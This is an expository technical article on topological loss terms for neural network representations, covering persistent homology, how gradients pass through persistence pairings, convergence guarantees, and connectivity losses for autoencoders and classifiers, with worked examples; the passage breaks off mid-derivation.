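# Topological loss terms for the internal representations of neural networks

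## Persistent homology of a network's representations

A topological loss term is a part of a neural network's training objective that depends on the shape of the network's internal representations: how many clusters they form, at what distances the clusters join, and whether they contain loops. An ordinary objective rewards correct outputs but doesn't directly constrain how the network's activations lie relative to one another, so the topological term adds that constraint. Nearly all such terms use persistent homology, a method from computational topology that records which clusters, loops and cavities a set of points has at every distance scale. Carrière, Ike and colleagues (2026), in *Persistence-based topological optimization*, trace the basic way of computing gradients for these terms to work by Gameiro, Hiraoka and Obayashi in 2016. Researchers usually hope that a network with simpler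 or better-organised representations will overfit less, and that people will find those representations easier to interpret.

### Activations as a cloud of points

At a given layer of a network, each input produces a vector of activations, its representation. A batch of m inputs therefore produces a cloud of m points in a space with one dimension per unit of the layer. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) built such clouds from four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each model on the same 750 prompts and kept the hidden state of each prompt's last token at five layers, which gave 750 points per layer.

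An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps each input to a (usually much shorter) vector called the latent code, and a decoder, which approximately reconstructs the input from that code. The latent codes form the cloud of interest, and the space they lie in is called the latent space. Training minimises the reconstruction error, but many arrangements of the codes can allow a good reconstruction, so training can also use a second criterion to select among them.

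Topology describes the features of a shape that do not change when it is stretched or bent. A component is a connected piece, a loop is a closed path around a hole, and a void is an enclosed cavity. A circle has one component and one loop. A torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has one component, two independent loops and one void.

In a classifier, components show how classes cluster and merge, while a loop describes the shape of a single class's cloud and doesn't show whether that class is separate from the others. *HOLE* (2025), which presents an interpretability tool, therefore concentrates on components. Loops matter for other tasks, such as modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examines networks that learn this task and uses persistent homology on clouds of 3,481 points to tell whether a layer's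 representations resemble a disc, a torus or a circle.

### Complexes and filtrations

A finite set of points has no interesting topology, since m separate points are just m components. We therefore connect points that lie close together, which produces a simplicial complex. This is a collection of simplices (points, edges, filled triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues) that contains every face of each of its members. For example, if a triangle belongs to the complex, so do its three edges and three corners.

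Homology counts the holes in a complex by linear algebra. With coefficients in the field of two elements, the boundary $\partial$ of an edge is the sum of its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is the sum of its three edges. A cycle is a sum of edges whose boundary vanishes because every vertex occurs in it an even number of times. Some cycles enclose a hole and others merely run around a region that triangles already fill, so homology discards the second kind:

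$$H_p = \ker \partial_p \,/\, \operatorname{im} \partial_{p+1}.$$

The dimension of $H_0$ is the number of components, that of $H_1$ the number of independent loops, and that of $H_2$ the number of voids. The three edges of an empty triangle form one loop, and filling in the triangle removes that loop.

Any single distance threshold for joining two points with an edge would be arbitrary, so persistent homology uses all thresholds in turn. The Vietoris-Rips complex at threshold $\varepsilon$ contains a simplex whenever all pairwise distances among its vertices are at most $\varepsilon$. As the threshold grows, the complex gains simplices and never loses any, and this growing family of complexes is the Vietoris-Rips filtration. Each topological feature has a birth, the threshold at which it appears, and a death, the threshold at which it merges with another component or fills in, and its persistence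 is the difference between the two. Some authors, including Carrière and colleagues, index the filtration by half the distance, so their birth and death values need doubling before a comparison.

The persistence diagram is the collection of all birth-death pairs. When the pairs are plotted with birth on one axis and death on the other, they all lie on one side of the diagonal where birth equals death, and short-lived features lie near that diagonal. A barcode shows the same data as a row of bars. One component never dies, because everything is connected at a large enough threshold, and topological losses normally leave that component out.

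The construction requires only the matrix of pairwise distances, so it is practical for activations with thousands of dimensions. For the same reason, one can compare the diagram of a batch of images with the diagram of their two-dimensional latent codes, even though the two point clouds are in different spaces. However, the births and deaths depend on the scale of the activations. If a network doubles all its activations, every birth and death doubles too, even though the clusters' relative arrangement is unchanged.

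### Four points on a line

For example, a batch of four inputs might have the one-dimensional representations 0, 1, 3 and 7. At threshold 0 there are four components. The six edges between the points then enter in order of length.

| Threshold | Edge that enters | Components afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 to 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 to 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 to 7 | 1 |

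The 0-dimensional diagram therefore contains the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 4), together with the component that never dies. The edge of length 3 merges nothing because its endpoints already belong to the same component. It closes a cycle through the points 0, 1 and 3, but the triangle on those points enters at the same threshold and fills the cycle, so the loop has persistence zero. The same happens at thresholds 6 and 7. A lasting loop in a Vietoris-Rips filtration needs at least four points. For example, the corners of a square with side 1 form a loop at threshold 1, which survives until the diagonals enter at about 1.41.

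The three edges that merge components, with lengths 1, 2 and 4, are also the edges of the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points. The merging edges form such a tree in every point cloud. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to find the tree, goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps an edge exactly when its endpoints are not yet connected. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this rule in a short proof. After each edge, the algorithm's partial tree and the filtration have the same components, so the algorithm keeps exactly the edges that merge components. A cloud of n points has n − 1 such edges. Tracking components therefore requires no triangles or linear algebra.

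Besides the diagram, the computation produces a persistence pairing, which records the simplex that creates each feature and the simplex that destroys it. For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7, the pairing matches the death at 4 to the edge between 3 and 7. A loss needs this information because it identifies the distance that training has to change. The diagram alone does not record it. The points 0, 4, 6 and 7 have gaps of 4, 2 and 1, so they have the same diagram as 0, 1, 3 and 7, although the isolated point is at the other end. A loss that compared only diagrams would be zero for these two clouds, even if the isolated point represented a different input in each.

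### A noisy circle

One hundred points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 produce a long-lived loop. Neighbours lie about 0.063 apart, so at that threshold the whole ring connects at once and a loop is born. As the threshold rises, longer edges and their triangles enter, but they only thicken the band around the hole until the threshold reaches about 1.75. The first triangles large enough to enclose the centre then enter, and the loop dies. Its persistence is about 1.69, over twenty-five times the spacing of the points.

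Disturbing the points a little makes the gaps uneven, so the loop is born somewhat later, at roughly the widest gap in the ring. Small loops may also appear where a few neighbours happen to surround an empty patch, but they vanish almost immediately. In the diagram, the real loop lies far from the diagonal and the accidental ones close to it. Users of persistent homology commonly treat features far from the diagonal as signal and those near it as noise. This convention can mislead, since a small but genuine loop looks the same as an accident of sampling.

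### Stability

If training is to act on a diagram, it matters that small movements of the points in the representation cause only small changes in the diagram. The standard way to compare two diagrams is the bottleneck distance. A matching pairs each point of either diagram with a point of the other or with the diagonal, and is measured by the largest shift in a birth or death value that it requires. The bottleneck distance is the smallest such shift over all matchings. Matching a feature to the diagonal requires a shift of half its persistence, so brief features can be ignored with little effect on the distance.

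Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, give the theorem in the form that suits representations:

$$d_b\big(\mathrm{Dgm}(X), \mathrm{Dgm}(Y)\big) \le 2\, d_{GH}(X, Y).$$

The right-hand side, twice the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, is the largest change in any pairwise distance under the best correspondence between the points of X and those of Y. If no pairwise distance changes by more than $\varepsilon$, every simplex present in the first filtration at threshold a is present in the second by $a + \varepsilon$, and vice versa, so the thresholds at which a lasting feature appears and disappears each shift by at most $\varepsilon$.

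If each point moves by at most $\delta$, each pairwise distance changes by at most $2\delta$, so the diagram also changes by at most $2\delta$. Four points are enough to reach this bound. Moving the point at 3 to 2.9 and the point at 7 to 7.1 changes the deaths to 1, 1.9 and 4.2. The largest shift, from 4 to 4.2, is exactly twice the 0.1 that each of the two points moved.

The theorem covers small movements of all the points, but it does not protect against a single stray point. An extra point at the centre of the circle above connects to every point on the ring at threshold 1. The triangles between it and each neighbouring pair then fill the disc, so the loop dies at 1 instead of 1.75. One input out of 101 thus removes over two fifths of the loop's persistence. The converse of the theorem is also false, because similar diagrams do not imply similar point clouds, as the two four-point clouds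 with identical diagrams show.

### From measuring a shape to training for it

Much work with persistent homology only measures networks. Malhotra and colleagues, for instance, followed their clouds of 750 prompts through fine-tuning on data about helpful and harmless answers, and found that most of the topological change came early. Simple statistics such as the cloud's average position and spread soon settled, while the loops kept changing, so the diagrams seem to contain information that those statistics don't. It is less clear whether this information matters for behaviour. In three of the four models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed around 2 to 3 per cent throughout. This may mean that topology reveals changes that coarse behavioural tests don't detect, or that topology can change a good deal without much consequence.

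A topological loss goes further and intervenes. Its general form is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the first term is the usual classification or reconstruction error, and the second is a function of a persistence diagram or pairing. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the topological term, and practitioners often choose it by cross-validation. The sum is useful only if the second term has a gradient with respect to the weights. The four-point example already suggests why it can: each death value is an ordinary distance between two particular points.

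The loss term can act on an autoencoder's latent space or a classifier's hidden layer, where the persistence diagram comes from a point cloud. It can also act on a classifier's output function. The filtration then orders inputs by the classifier's score instead of by the distances between them, and the features are the pieces and holes of the region assigned to one class.

A topological loss constrains the shape that the data take, whereas a topographic loss constrains which of a layer's units resemble each other. Topographic losses arrange the units on a sheet and push neighbouring units towards similar weights or responses. Truong and Hasson (2025) did this with an 11-by-11 grid of units in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*.

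Some topological losses are designed to preserve the topology of the input. *Topological Autoencoders* (Moor, Horn et al., 2020) computes the persistent homology of each batch twice, once on the inputs and once on their latent codes, and penalises differences between the two. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the encoder maps them to 0, 1, 3 and 5. The last merge then happens at distance 2 instead of 4, so the loss pushes the last two codes apart. Because the method takes the input distances as the standard, its result is only as meaningful as those distances, and distances between raw images may not be meaningful.

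Other losses impose a topology that the designer has chosen. A designer might want all merges to happen at distance 2, in which case the codes at 0 and 1 must move apart and those at 3 and 7 must move closer together. A designer might also want a ring because the data come from something periodic. Carrière and colleagues treat preservation as a special case of this, with the input's diagram as the target. This is mathematically correct, but choosing the topology adds a risk, because the designer can choose a shape that the data do not have.

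The remaining aim is to penalise complexity of any form. The simplest such penalty is total persistence, which Carrière and colleagues define as half the sum of the squared persistences. For the four points it is (1 + 4 + 16)/2 = 10.5, and it reaches zero only when all four coincide. On a cloud of representations, this penalty pulls all the points into one spot unless the task loss counteracts it. A milder version counts only features whose persistence is below a cutoff, so it removes small features and leaves large ones alone. If the sign is reversed to reward persistence, a cloud can always lower the loss by expanding. When Carrière and colleagues enlarged the loop in a noisy circle of 100 points with one outlier near the centre, they had to add a term that penalised points for leaving a square of side 4.

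## How a gradient passes through persistent homology

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each activation. A loss based on persistent homology normally has these derivatives, even though the central step of the computation is a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether each edge merges two components and whether each triangle fills a loop. A small enough movement of the points normally leaves these decisions unchanged. It changes only the distances at which components merge and loops fill, and those distances have ordinary derivatives.

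### Why the pairing stays fixed

The computation has two parts. The first finds the persistence pairing using only the order in which simplices enter the filtration. The second looks up the threshold at which each paired simplex enters, which gives the births and deaths. A simplex enters a Vietoris-Rips filtration together with its longest edge, so every birth or death is zero or the length of one particular edge.

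Carrière, Chazal and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing persistent homology based functions*, describe the map from thresholds to diagram as a permutation. For example, the full complex on the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 has 15 simplices. The four points enter at 0, the six edges at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, the four triangles at 3, 6, 7 and 7, and the tetrahedron at 7. If we keep the features with zero persistence, the diagram is (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 4), (3, 3), (6, 6), (7, 7), (7, 7) and one birth at 0 without a death. These are the same 15 numbers, rearranged. Each number in the diagram is a copy of one threshold, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that threshold and 0 with respect to the others.

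The pairing depends only on the order of the distances. Here the six distances differ from one another by at least 1. If every point moves by less than 0.25, every distance changes by less than 0.5, so their order stays the same and so does the pairing. The last merge therefore still happens at the distance between the third and fourth points.

### From an edge to the network's weights

Suppose that an edge joins the representations $z_i$ and $z_j$. The gradient of its length is

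$$\frac{\partial \|z_i - z_j\|}{\partial z_i} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|z_i - z_j\|}, \qquad \frac{\partial \|z_i - z_j\|}{\partial z_j} = \frac{z_j - z_i}{\|z_i - z_j\|},$$

and zero for every other point. These are opposite unit vectors. Moving either endpoint directly away from the other lengthens the edge at rate 1, however long the edge already is.

The chain rule does the rest. If feature k has birth $b_k$ and death $d_k$, the gradient of the topological loss with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

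$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \sum_k \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}}{\partial b_k}\frac{\partial b_k}{\partial z_i} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}}{\partial d_k}\frac{\partial d_k}{\partial z_i} \right).$$

The inner sum gives the gradient on each representation, and the outer sum is ordinary backpropagation through the network. All inputs pass through the same weights, so an update computed from two representations usually moves the others too.

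In the four-point example, the sum of the 0-dimensional persistences is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Writing the points as $x_1$ to $x_4$, this sum is

$$(x_2 - x_1) + (x_3 - x_2) + (x_4 - x_3) = x_4 - x_1,$$

and its gradient is (−1, 0, 0, 1). Only the two end points move. Each inner point belongs to two edges of the minimum spanning tree, which pull it in opposite directions with equal force. A descent step of size 0.1 gives the points 0.1, 1, 3 and 6.9, and the sum falls to 6.8.

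If the loss is instead half the sum of the squared persistences, each pull is weighted by the length of its edge. The gradient is then (−1, −1, −2, 4), so all four points move. A step of the same size takes them to 0.1, 1.1, 3.2 and 6.6, and the loss falls from 10.5 to about 8.5. The longest gap shrinks from 4 to 3.4, while the middle one grows from 2 to 2.1. In more than one dimension, the pulls on an inner point usually don't cancel exactly even with the plain sum, because two edges that meet at a point rarely lie on one line.

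### When two distances tie

The argument above assumes a fixed order of distances, and that order changes when two distances become equal. Many such ties are harmless. If the fourth point slides from 7 to below 5, its gap to the third point becomes shorter than the gap between the second and third. Those two edges swap places in the order, but both remain in the minimum spanning tree, and the total doesn't depend on which merge comes first. Every Vietoris-Rips filtration also has a permanent tie, because a triangle enters together with its longest edge. This tie is harmless too, since both thresholds are the same distance and change together.

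A tie matters when it changes which edges are in the tree. Suppose the points are A = (−5, 0), B = (5, 0) and C = (0, 12). A and B merge at distance 10, and C is exactly 13 from both. If C moves slightly to the right, it joins the others through B, and if it moves slightly to the left, through A. The death value changes continuously, falling to about 12.96 for a shift of 0.1 in either direction, but the gradient at C jumps from (5, 12)/13 on the left to (−5, 12)/13 on the right.

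There is no single gradient at the tie, so optimisation theory uses the Clarke subdifferential, which contains the limits of the gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. Here it contains every vector on the line segment from (−5, 12)/13 to (5, 12)/13. Software breaks the tie by a fixed or random rule, which selects one of the segment's two endpoints. If the loss shrinks the distance, this choice decides whether C moves toward A or B. If the loss enlarges the distance, C can zigzag across the middle line as it rises, because a step directly away from the nearer point also carries C sideways over the line, where the other point is nearer.

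Exact ties between distances should be rare in a trained representation. *Connectivity-Optimized Representation Learning via Persistent Homology* (Hofer, Kwitt and colleagues, 2019) proves differentiability for batches in which all pairwise distances differ. It argues that they differ almost surely if no single latent code has positive probability. That condition is slightly too weak. For example, if codes are spread over two unit circles with the same centre in perpendicular planes of a four-dimensional space, every code on one circle is $\sqrt{2}$ from every code on the other. A sufficient condition is that the codes have a probability density on the latent space. A more practical problem is that a layer that sets negative values to zero can map several inputs to the same vector. The distance between them is then 0, and the unit vector in the gradient formula is undefined.

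### Loops

An edge creates a loop and a triangle destroys it, so the loop's persistence is the length of the triangle's longest edge minus the length of the edge that created the loop. Gameiro, Hiraoka and Obayashi call that longest edge the attaching edge in *Continuation of Point Clouds via Persistence Diagrams* (2015).

The points E = (3, 0), N = (0, 4), W = (−5, 0) and S = (0, −5) form a quadrilateral with sides of length 5, 5.83, 6.40 and 7.07 and diagonals of length 8 and 9. The side from W to S is the last side to enter, and it closes the loop at 7.07. The loop dies at 8, when the diagonal from E to W enters along with the triangles on either side of it. A tie-breaking rule decides which of these triangles the algorithm pairs with the loop, but both have the same longest edge, so the gradient is the same.

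The persistence is therefore about 0.93, and its gradient is as follows.

| Point | Gradient from the death edge | Gradient from the birth edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| N | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| W | (−1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (−0.29, −0.71) |
| S | (0, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

A step of size 0.1 along this gradient lengthens the diagonal, brings W and S closer together, and raises the persistence to about 1.19. N does not move, although it is one of the loop's four corners. On a ring of 100 points, the gradient of the main loop's persistence still acts on at most four points, and this sparsity can slow training.

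### The computation step by step

One training step with a topological loss runs as follows.

1. The network maps a batch of m inputs to m representations, and the program computes the matrix of their pairwise distances.
2. The program assigns each simplex its threshold and sorts the simplices, with every simplex placed after its own faces and a fixed rule for the remaining ties.
3. It goes through the sorted list. Each new simplex either creates a feature or destroys one of the next lower dimension, and in the second case the program records the pair. If the loss uses only components, Kruskal's algorithm is enough.
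4. For each pair, it reads the birth and death from the corresponding entries of the distance matrix.
5. It computes the loss from these values and adds it, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the task loss.
6. The backward pass sends the derivatives to the selected distances, then to their endpoints, and finally to the weights.

Sorting and pairing return only indices, so the software doesn't differentiate them. As Carrière, Chazal and colleagues point out, reading off the values at those indices reindexes an array, an operation that libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can differentiate. The program recomputes the pairing at every step because the batch and the weights change.

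### From an inverse problem to a general tool

In a 2016 journal article, Gameiro and colleagues studied materials such as silica glass. Certain curves in a glass's persistence diagram distinguish it from a liquid or a crystal, and they wanted to know which rearrangement of the atoms would produce a given change in the diagram. Their method moves the diagram towards a target in small steps. At each step it finds a point cloud with the new diagram by the Newton-Raphson method, a standard way to solve equations using derivatives. Since many clouds share a diagram, the method takes the one closest to the previous cloud. The target may be a diagram that no cloud has, and they had no general test for this.

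Other researchers then derived gradients for particular applications. Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning*, turned the idea into a general component for PyTorch. Their layer maps each birth or death back to the simplex responsible for it, and works with distances between points or with values on a grid, such as the pixels of an image. It supports a family of losses,

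$$\mathcal{E}(p, q, i_0) = \sum_{i \ge i_0} |d_i - b_i|^p \left(\frac{d_i + b_i}{2}\right)^q,$$

in which the features run from most to least persistent. For loops, starting at $i_0 = 2$ and minimising leaves the largest loop alone and shrinks the rest. A larger p puts more weight on persistent features, and a larger q on features that occur late in the filtration. With different settings, Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues moved the same 100 random points into clusters or around holes. They also penalised the coefficients of linear regressions with 100 features and saw some benefit, but they didn't claim that their penalties were better than other regularisers.

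These methods treated a diagram as a list of numbers, although it is an unordered collection whose size can change. *A Framework for Differential Calculus on Persistence Barcodes* (Leygonie, Oudot and Tillmann, 2019) justified this by showing that, near most point clouds, one can write the diagram as an ordered list whose entries vary smoothly, and differentiate the list. It also proved that the gradient of the final loss doesn't depend on the order chosen. In the four-point example, the points move the same way whether the deaths are listed as (1, 2, 4) or (4, 1, 2).

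The stability theorem bounds how fast a diagram can change, and real-valued functions with such a bound are differentiable almost everywhere. But this argument gives no formula for the gradient, and it doesn't guarantee that the gradient exists throughout any neighbourhood. Leygonie and colleagues obtained both the formula and the guarantee on an open and dense set of point clouds, which includes all clouds with distinct points and distinct pairwise distances.

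### What the convergence theorem guarantees

A gradient that exists at most points doesn't by itself ensure that descent settles down, since the iterates may keep crossing ties. Carrière, Chazal and colleagues addressed this with the update

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha_k (g_k + \zeta_k), \qquad g_k \in \partial \mathcal{L}(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the step size, $\zeta_k$ is random noise and $\partial \mathcal{L}$ is the Clarke subdifferential. The loss must be locally Lipschitz, which means that its rate of change is bounded near every point. It must also be definable, which excludes functions that oscillate infinitely often in a small region. Polynomials, square roots, maxima and exponentials are all allowed, and so are the usual filtrations and losses.

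Under three further conditions, the loss values almost surely converge and every limit point of the iterates is critical, meaning that its subdifferential contains zero:

- The step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with $\alpha_k = 1/k$.
- The iterates stay bounded.
- The noise has mean zero given the past, and its variance is bounded on bounded sets.

The result follows from a general theorem on stochastic subgradient descent by Davis, Drusvyatskiy, Kakade and Lee. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) explains that the theorem covers nearly any function that arises in training deep networks, so it still applies to an ordinary task loss with a definable topological term added. *Differentiability and Optimization of Multiparameter Persistent Homology* (2024) extends the argument to filtrations with several thresholds at once, such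 as distance and density.

Some common practices violate these conditions. A constant learning rate violates the first because the sum of its squares over all steps is infinite. A loss that rewards persistence can violate the second because the point cloud can keep expanding.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee a good solution, because a critical point can be a local minimum, a saddle point or a maximum. For example, suppose we place the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line in the plane and use a loss that rewards the persistence of loops. Each loop is born and dies with the same edge, and this remains true if the points move slightly, so its persistence stays at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and the cloud is already at a critical point even though the loss is at its maximum. Descent without noise will never create a loop with positive persistence. Larger random clouds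 usually contain small loops that descent can enlarge, but which of them grow depends on the starting position.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In their survey, Carrière and colleagues call this basic method "vanilla gradient descent" and describe it as slow and erratic in practice, because each point in the diagram changes at most two filtration values per step.

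## Controlling the connectivity of a representation

In 2019 Hofer and colleagues used a loss that depends only on connected components to control the distances at which an autoencoder's latent codes merge. A year later the same group applied nearly the same formula to classifiers trained on a few hundred labelled images. Both methods aim for dense, evenly spaced representations, so that a new example is likely to be close to known examples of its class.

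### The connectivity loss

A batch S of b latent codes has b − 1 merging distances, which are the edge lengths of its minimum spanning tree. The connectivity loss compares each of them with a target $\eta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\eta(S) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \mathrm{MST}(S)} |\eta - e|.$$

For the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 and a target of 2, the loss is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

| Edge | Length | Contribution to the loss | Effect of a descent step |
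|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | Pushes the points apart |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
| 3 to 7 | 4 | 2 | Pulls the points together |

A step of size 0.1 moves the points to −0.1, 1.1, 3.1 and 6.9, and the loss falls to 2.6. Because the loss uses absolute values, an edge contributes a gradient of the same size however far its length is from the target. The target also prevents the collapse that total persistence encourages. If all four points coincided, every merging distance would be 0 and the loss would be 6, twice its starting value.

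Many arrangements of the codes have zero loss, because the loss fixes their spacing but not their layout. On a line, the codes must be evenly spaced, for example at 0, 2, 4 and 6. In the plane, they can also be the corners of a square with side 2.

Like any loss computed from the diagram alone, it also does not depend on which input receives which code, so the two most similar images may end up at opposite ends of the row. Hofer and colleagues illustrated this with 1,500 points from three Gaussian clusters in the plane. They trained a small network on the connectivity loss alone, with a target of 2 and batches of 50, and the network spread the points into a roughly homogeneous cloud. That objective had no term to preserve information about the original data. In an autoencoder, the reconstruction loss preserves this information because the decoder has to recover each input from its code.

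### What controlled batches imply for larger samples

Training controls batches of a fixed size, but a later task may use more points. To relate the larger sets to the training batches, Hofer and colleagues call a finite set $\alpha$-$\beta$-connected if its smallest merging distance is $\alpha$ and its largest is $\beta$. Ideally both would equal $\eta$, but the reconstruction loss competes with the connectivity loss, so in practice the merging distances fall in an interval around $\eta$.

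Their densification result is that if every batch of size b from a set of m points is $\alpha$-$\beta$-connected, with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every batch, then each point has at least m − b + 1 neighbours within distance $\beta$. Suppose some point had only m − b neighbours within $\beta$. The other b − 1 points would be farther away, and together with the first point they would form a batch of size b. In that batch, the first point could join the rest only at a distance above $\beta$, which contradicts the assumption.

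With batches of 100, each point in a set of 100 is guaranteed at least one neighbour within $\beta$. In a set of 120, each point is guaranteed at least 21 such neighbours, and in a set of 1,000, at least 901. Density thus grows with the sample size, even though training used at most 100 points at a time.

The guarantee requires a condition to hold for every batch, but training tests only a tiny fraction of them. A set of 120 points contains about $3 \times 10^{22}$ batches of 100, whereas 50 epochs on 50,000 images involve 25,000 batches. The untested batches can be much worse than the typical ones. Take 120 points on a line, spaced 1 apart. A random batch of 100 leaves out 20 scattered points, so its largest merging distance is usually 3 or 4. But one batch leaves out 20 consecutive points in the middle, and its largest merging distance is 21. The guarantee holds only with $\beta = 21$,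 where it is exact, since the first point on the line has 21 neighbours within that distance. It has only four within a distance of 4. Hofer and colleagues suggest estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the batches of the last training epoch, which in this example would make the result look far stronger than it is.

The premise also becomes less plausible as m grows. For 1,000 points it implies that each point has over nine tenths of the others within $\beta$, so the points form a single compact mass. No two points can be closer than $\alpha$, because the closest pair in any batch merges at the distance between them, which must be at least $\alpha$. If a class were two well-separated groups of 500, $\beta$ would have to reach from each point across the gap and most of the other group.

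There is a limit from geometry as well. Around any point of a sufficiently large set that satisfies the premise, at least b points lie within $\beta$ and at least $\alpha$ apart. Balls of radius $\alpha/2$ around them don't overlap, and only so many fit into the available volume. In a space of n dimensions this gives

$$b \le \left(\frac{2\beta}{\alpha} + 1\right)^{n} - 1.$$

For batches of 50 points in the plane, $\beta$ must be at least about 3.1 times $\alpha$. This agrees with the experiment on three Gaussian clusters, where the average merging distance ended slightly below 2 but the shortest and longest distances stayed far apart. For batches of 100 points in ten dimensions, the inequality holds even when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, so it does not rule out even spacing.

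### One-class learning

Hofer and colleagues tested the loss on one-class learning, in which a model sees examples of a single class and must decide whether a new image belongs to it. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with 160 latent dimensions on unlabelled images, using a target of 2 and batches of 100. They split the latent space into 16 branches of 10 dimensions and applied the connectivity loss to each branch separately. Distances between points in 160 dimensions vary little, so without this split the loss was small even before training and had hardly any effect.

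After training, a one-class model requires no further optimisation. It stores the codes $z_1, \dots, z_m$ of m images from the class and scores a new image with code z by

$$s(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{16} \#\left\{ i : \|z^j - z_i^j\|_1 \le \eta \right\},$$

where $z^j$ is the part of the code in branch j and the norm adds up absolute coordinate differences. The score counts the stored codes within $\eta$ of the new one, branch by branch. With 120 stored images it ranges from 0 to 1,920. Up to a constant factor, each branch's count is a kernel density estimate, which judges how likely a point is by the number of known points around it. Choosing the radius of such an estimate is normally a problem in itself, and here the training target supplies it.

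The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random member of the class scores higher than a random outsider, so guessing gives 0.5. The strongest baseline was ADT, which trains a separate network for each class to recognise which of 72 geometric transformations produced an image. The other baselines were a one-class support vector machine on autoencoder codes and three deep density or boundary models.

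| Test data | Connectivity model, 120 images per class | ADT, 120 images | ADT, 1,000 images | ADT, full training set | Best other baseline, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 0.75 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and CIFAR-20 groups the 100 classes into 20 broader ones. With 120 images per class, the connectivity model beat ADT on all three datasets and did slightly better than ADT with 1,000 images per class. With the full training sets, ADT was clearly ahead.

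Each autoencoder was trained on a different dataset from the one used for testing. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.73 on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet and 0.72 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. One trained on CIFAR-100 reached 0.72 on both. ADT would have needed 1,000 separate networks for ImageNet, which Hofer and colleagues estimated would take 75 hours on one graphics card. The merging distances transferred too. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-100 produced distances close to 2 on batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, much as it did on held-out CIFAR-100 images.

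In the small-sample comparison, the connectivity model had tens of thousands of unlabelled auxiliary images in addition to the 120 images that ADT had, so some of its advantage in the table may come from the auxiliary images. Two variations within the method are more informative about the loss itself. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.70 without branches and 0.78 with 16, although the reconstruction error was almost the same, so the arrangement of the codes mattered as well as the information they contained. Lowering the weight $\lambda$ to 1 let the reconstruction error dominate, which left the codes less evenly spaced and reduced the AUC.

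Densification alone cannot explain how the score distinguishes members of a class from outsiders. Suppose we add one outsider to 120 members of a class. If every batch of 100 from these 121 points were $\alpha$-$\beta$-connected, the outsider would also have at least 22 class members within $\beta$. The loss pushes towards this situation, because the training batches mixed all classes. The score must therefore distinguish them because the encoder places similar images near one another, which the reconstruction loss encourages. The connectivity loss seems to contribute a known scale at which counting neighbours is informative for almost any class.

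### Densifying each class separately

A connectivity loss could harm a classifier if it is applied to batches that mix classes. Suppose the points 0, 1 and 3 belong to one class and 7 to another. With a target distance of 2, the loss pulls 3 and 7 together, which narrows the gap between the classes. If the loss is applied to each class separately, it leaves out the edge between 3 and 7 and only pushes 0 and 1 apart.

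Hofer, Graf and colleagues (2020), in *Topologically Densified Distributions*, therefore built each batch of 128 images from eight sub-batches of 16, each from a single class. They computed the merging distances of every sub-batch in the 128-dimensional representation just before the final linear layer, and penalised their deviations from a target. They called the target $\beta$, and it has the same role as $\eta$ above:

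$$\mathcal{L}(B_1, \dots, B_8) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \; \sum_{e \,\in\, \mathrm{MST}(B_j)} |e - \beta|.$$

The usual cross-entropy loss has to separate the classes, since the penalty contains no distance between them.

Their theory links this penalty to accuracy on new images. A network with many parameters can classify all its training images correctly, so its accuracy on new ones depends on where the unseen members of a class land in the representation space. If most land close to correctly classified training images, and those training images are not too near a decision boundary, the network will classify most unseen members correctly. The researchers prove that connected samples force this kind of concentration.

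The argument considers a region M of the representation space that holds a share p of a class's probability, and a larger region that also includes everything within $\beta$ of M and holds a share q. Suppose that a random sample of b class members has some points in M, some outside the larger region, and none in the band between them. Every point in M is then at least $\beta$ from every point outside, so the sample cannot merge into one component below $\beta$. If samples do merge below $\beta$ with probability at least c, this bad event can have probability at most 1 − c:

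$$(p + 1 - q)^b - p^b - (1 - q)^b \le 1 - c.$$

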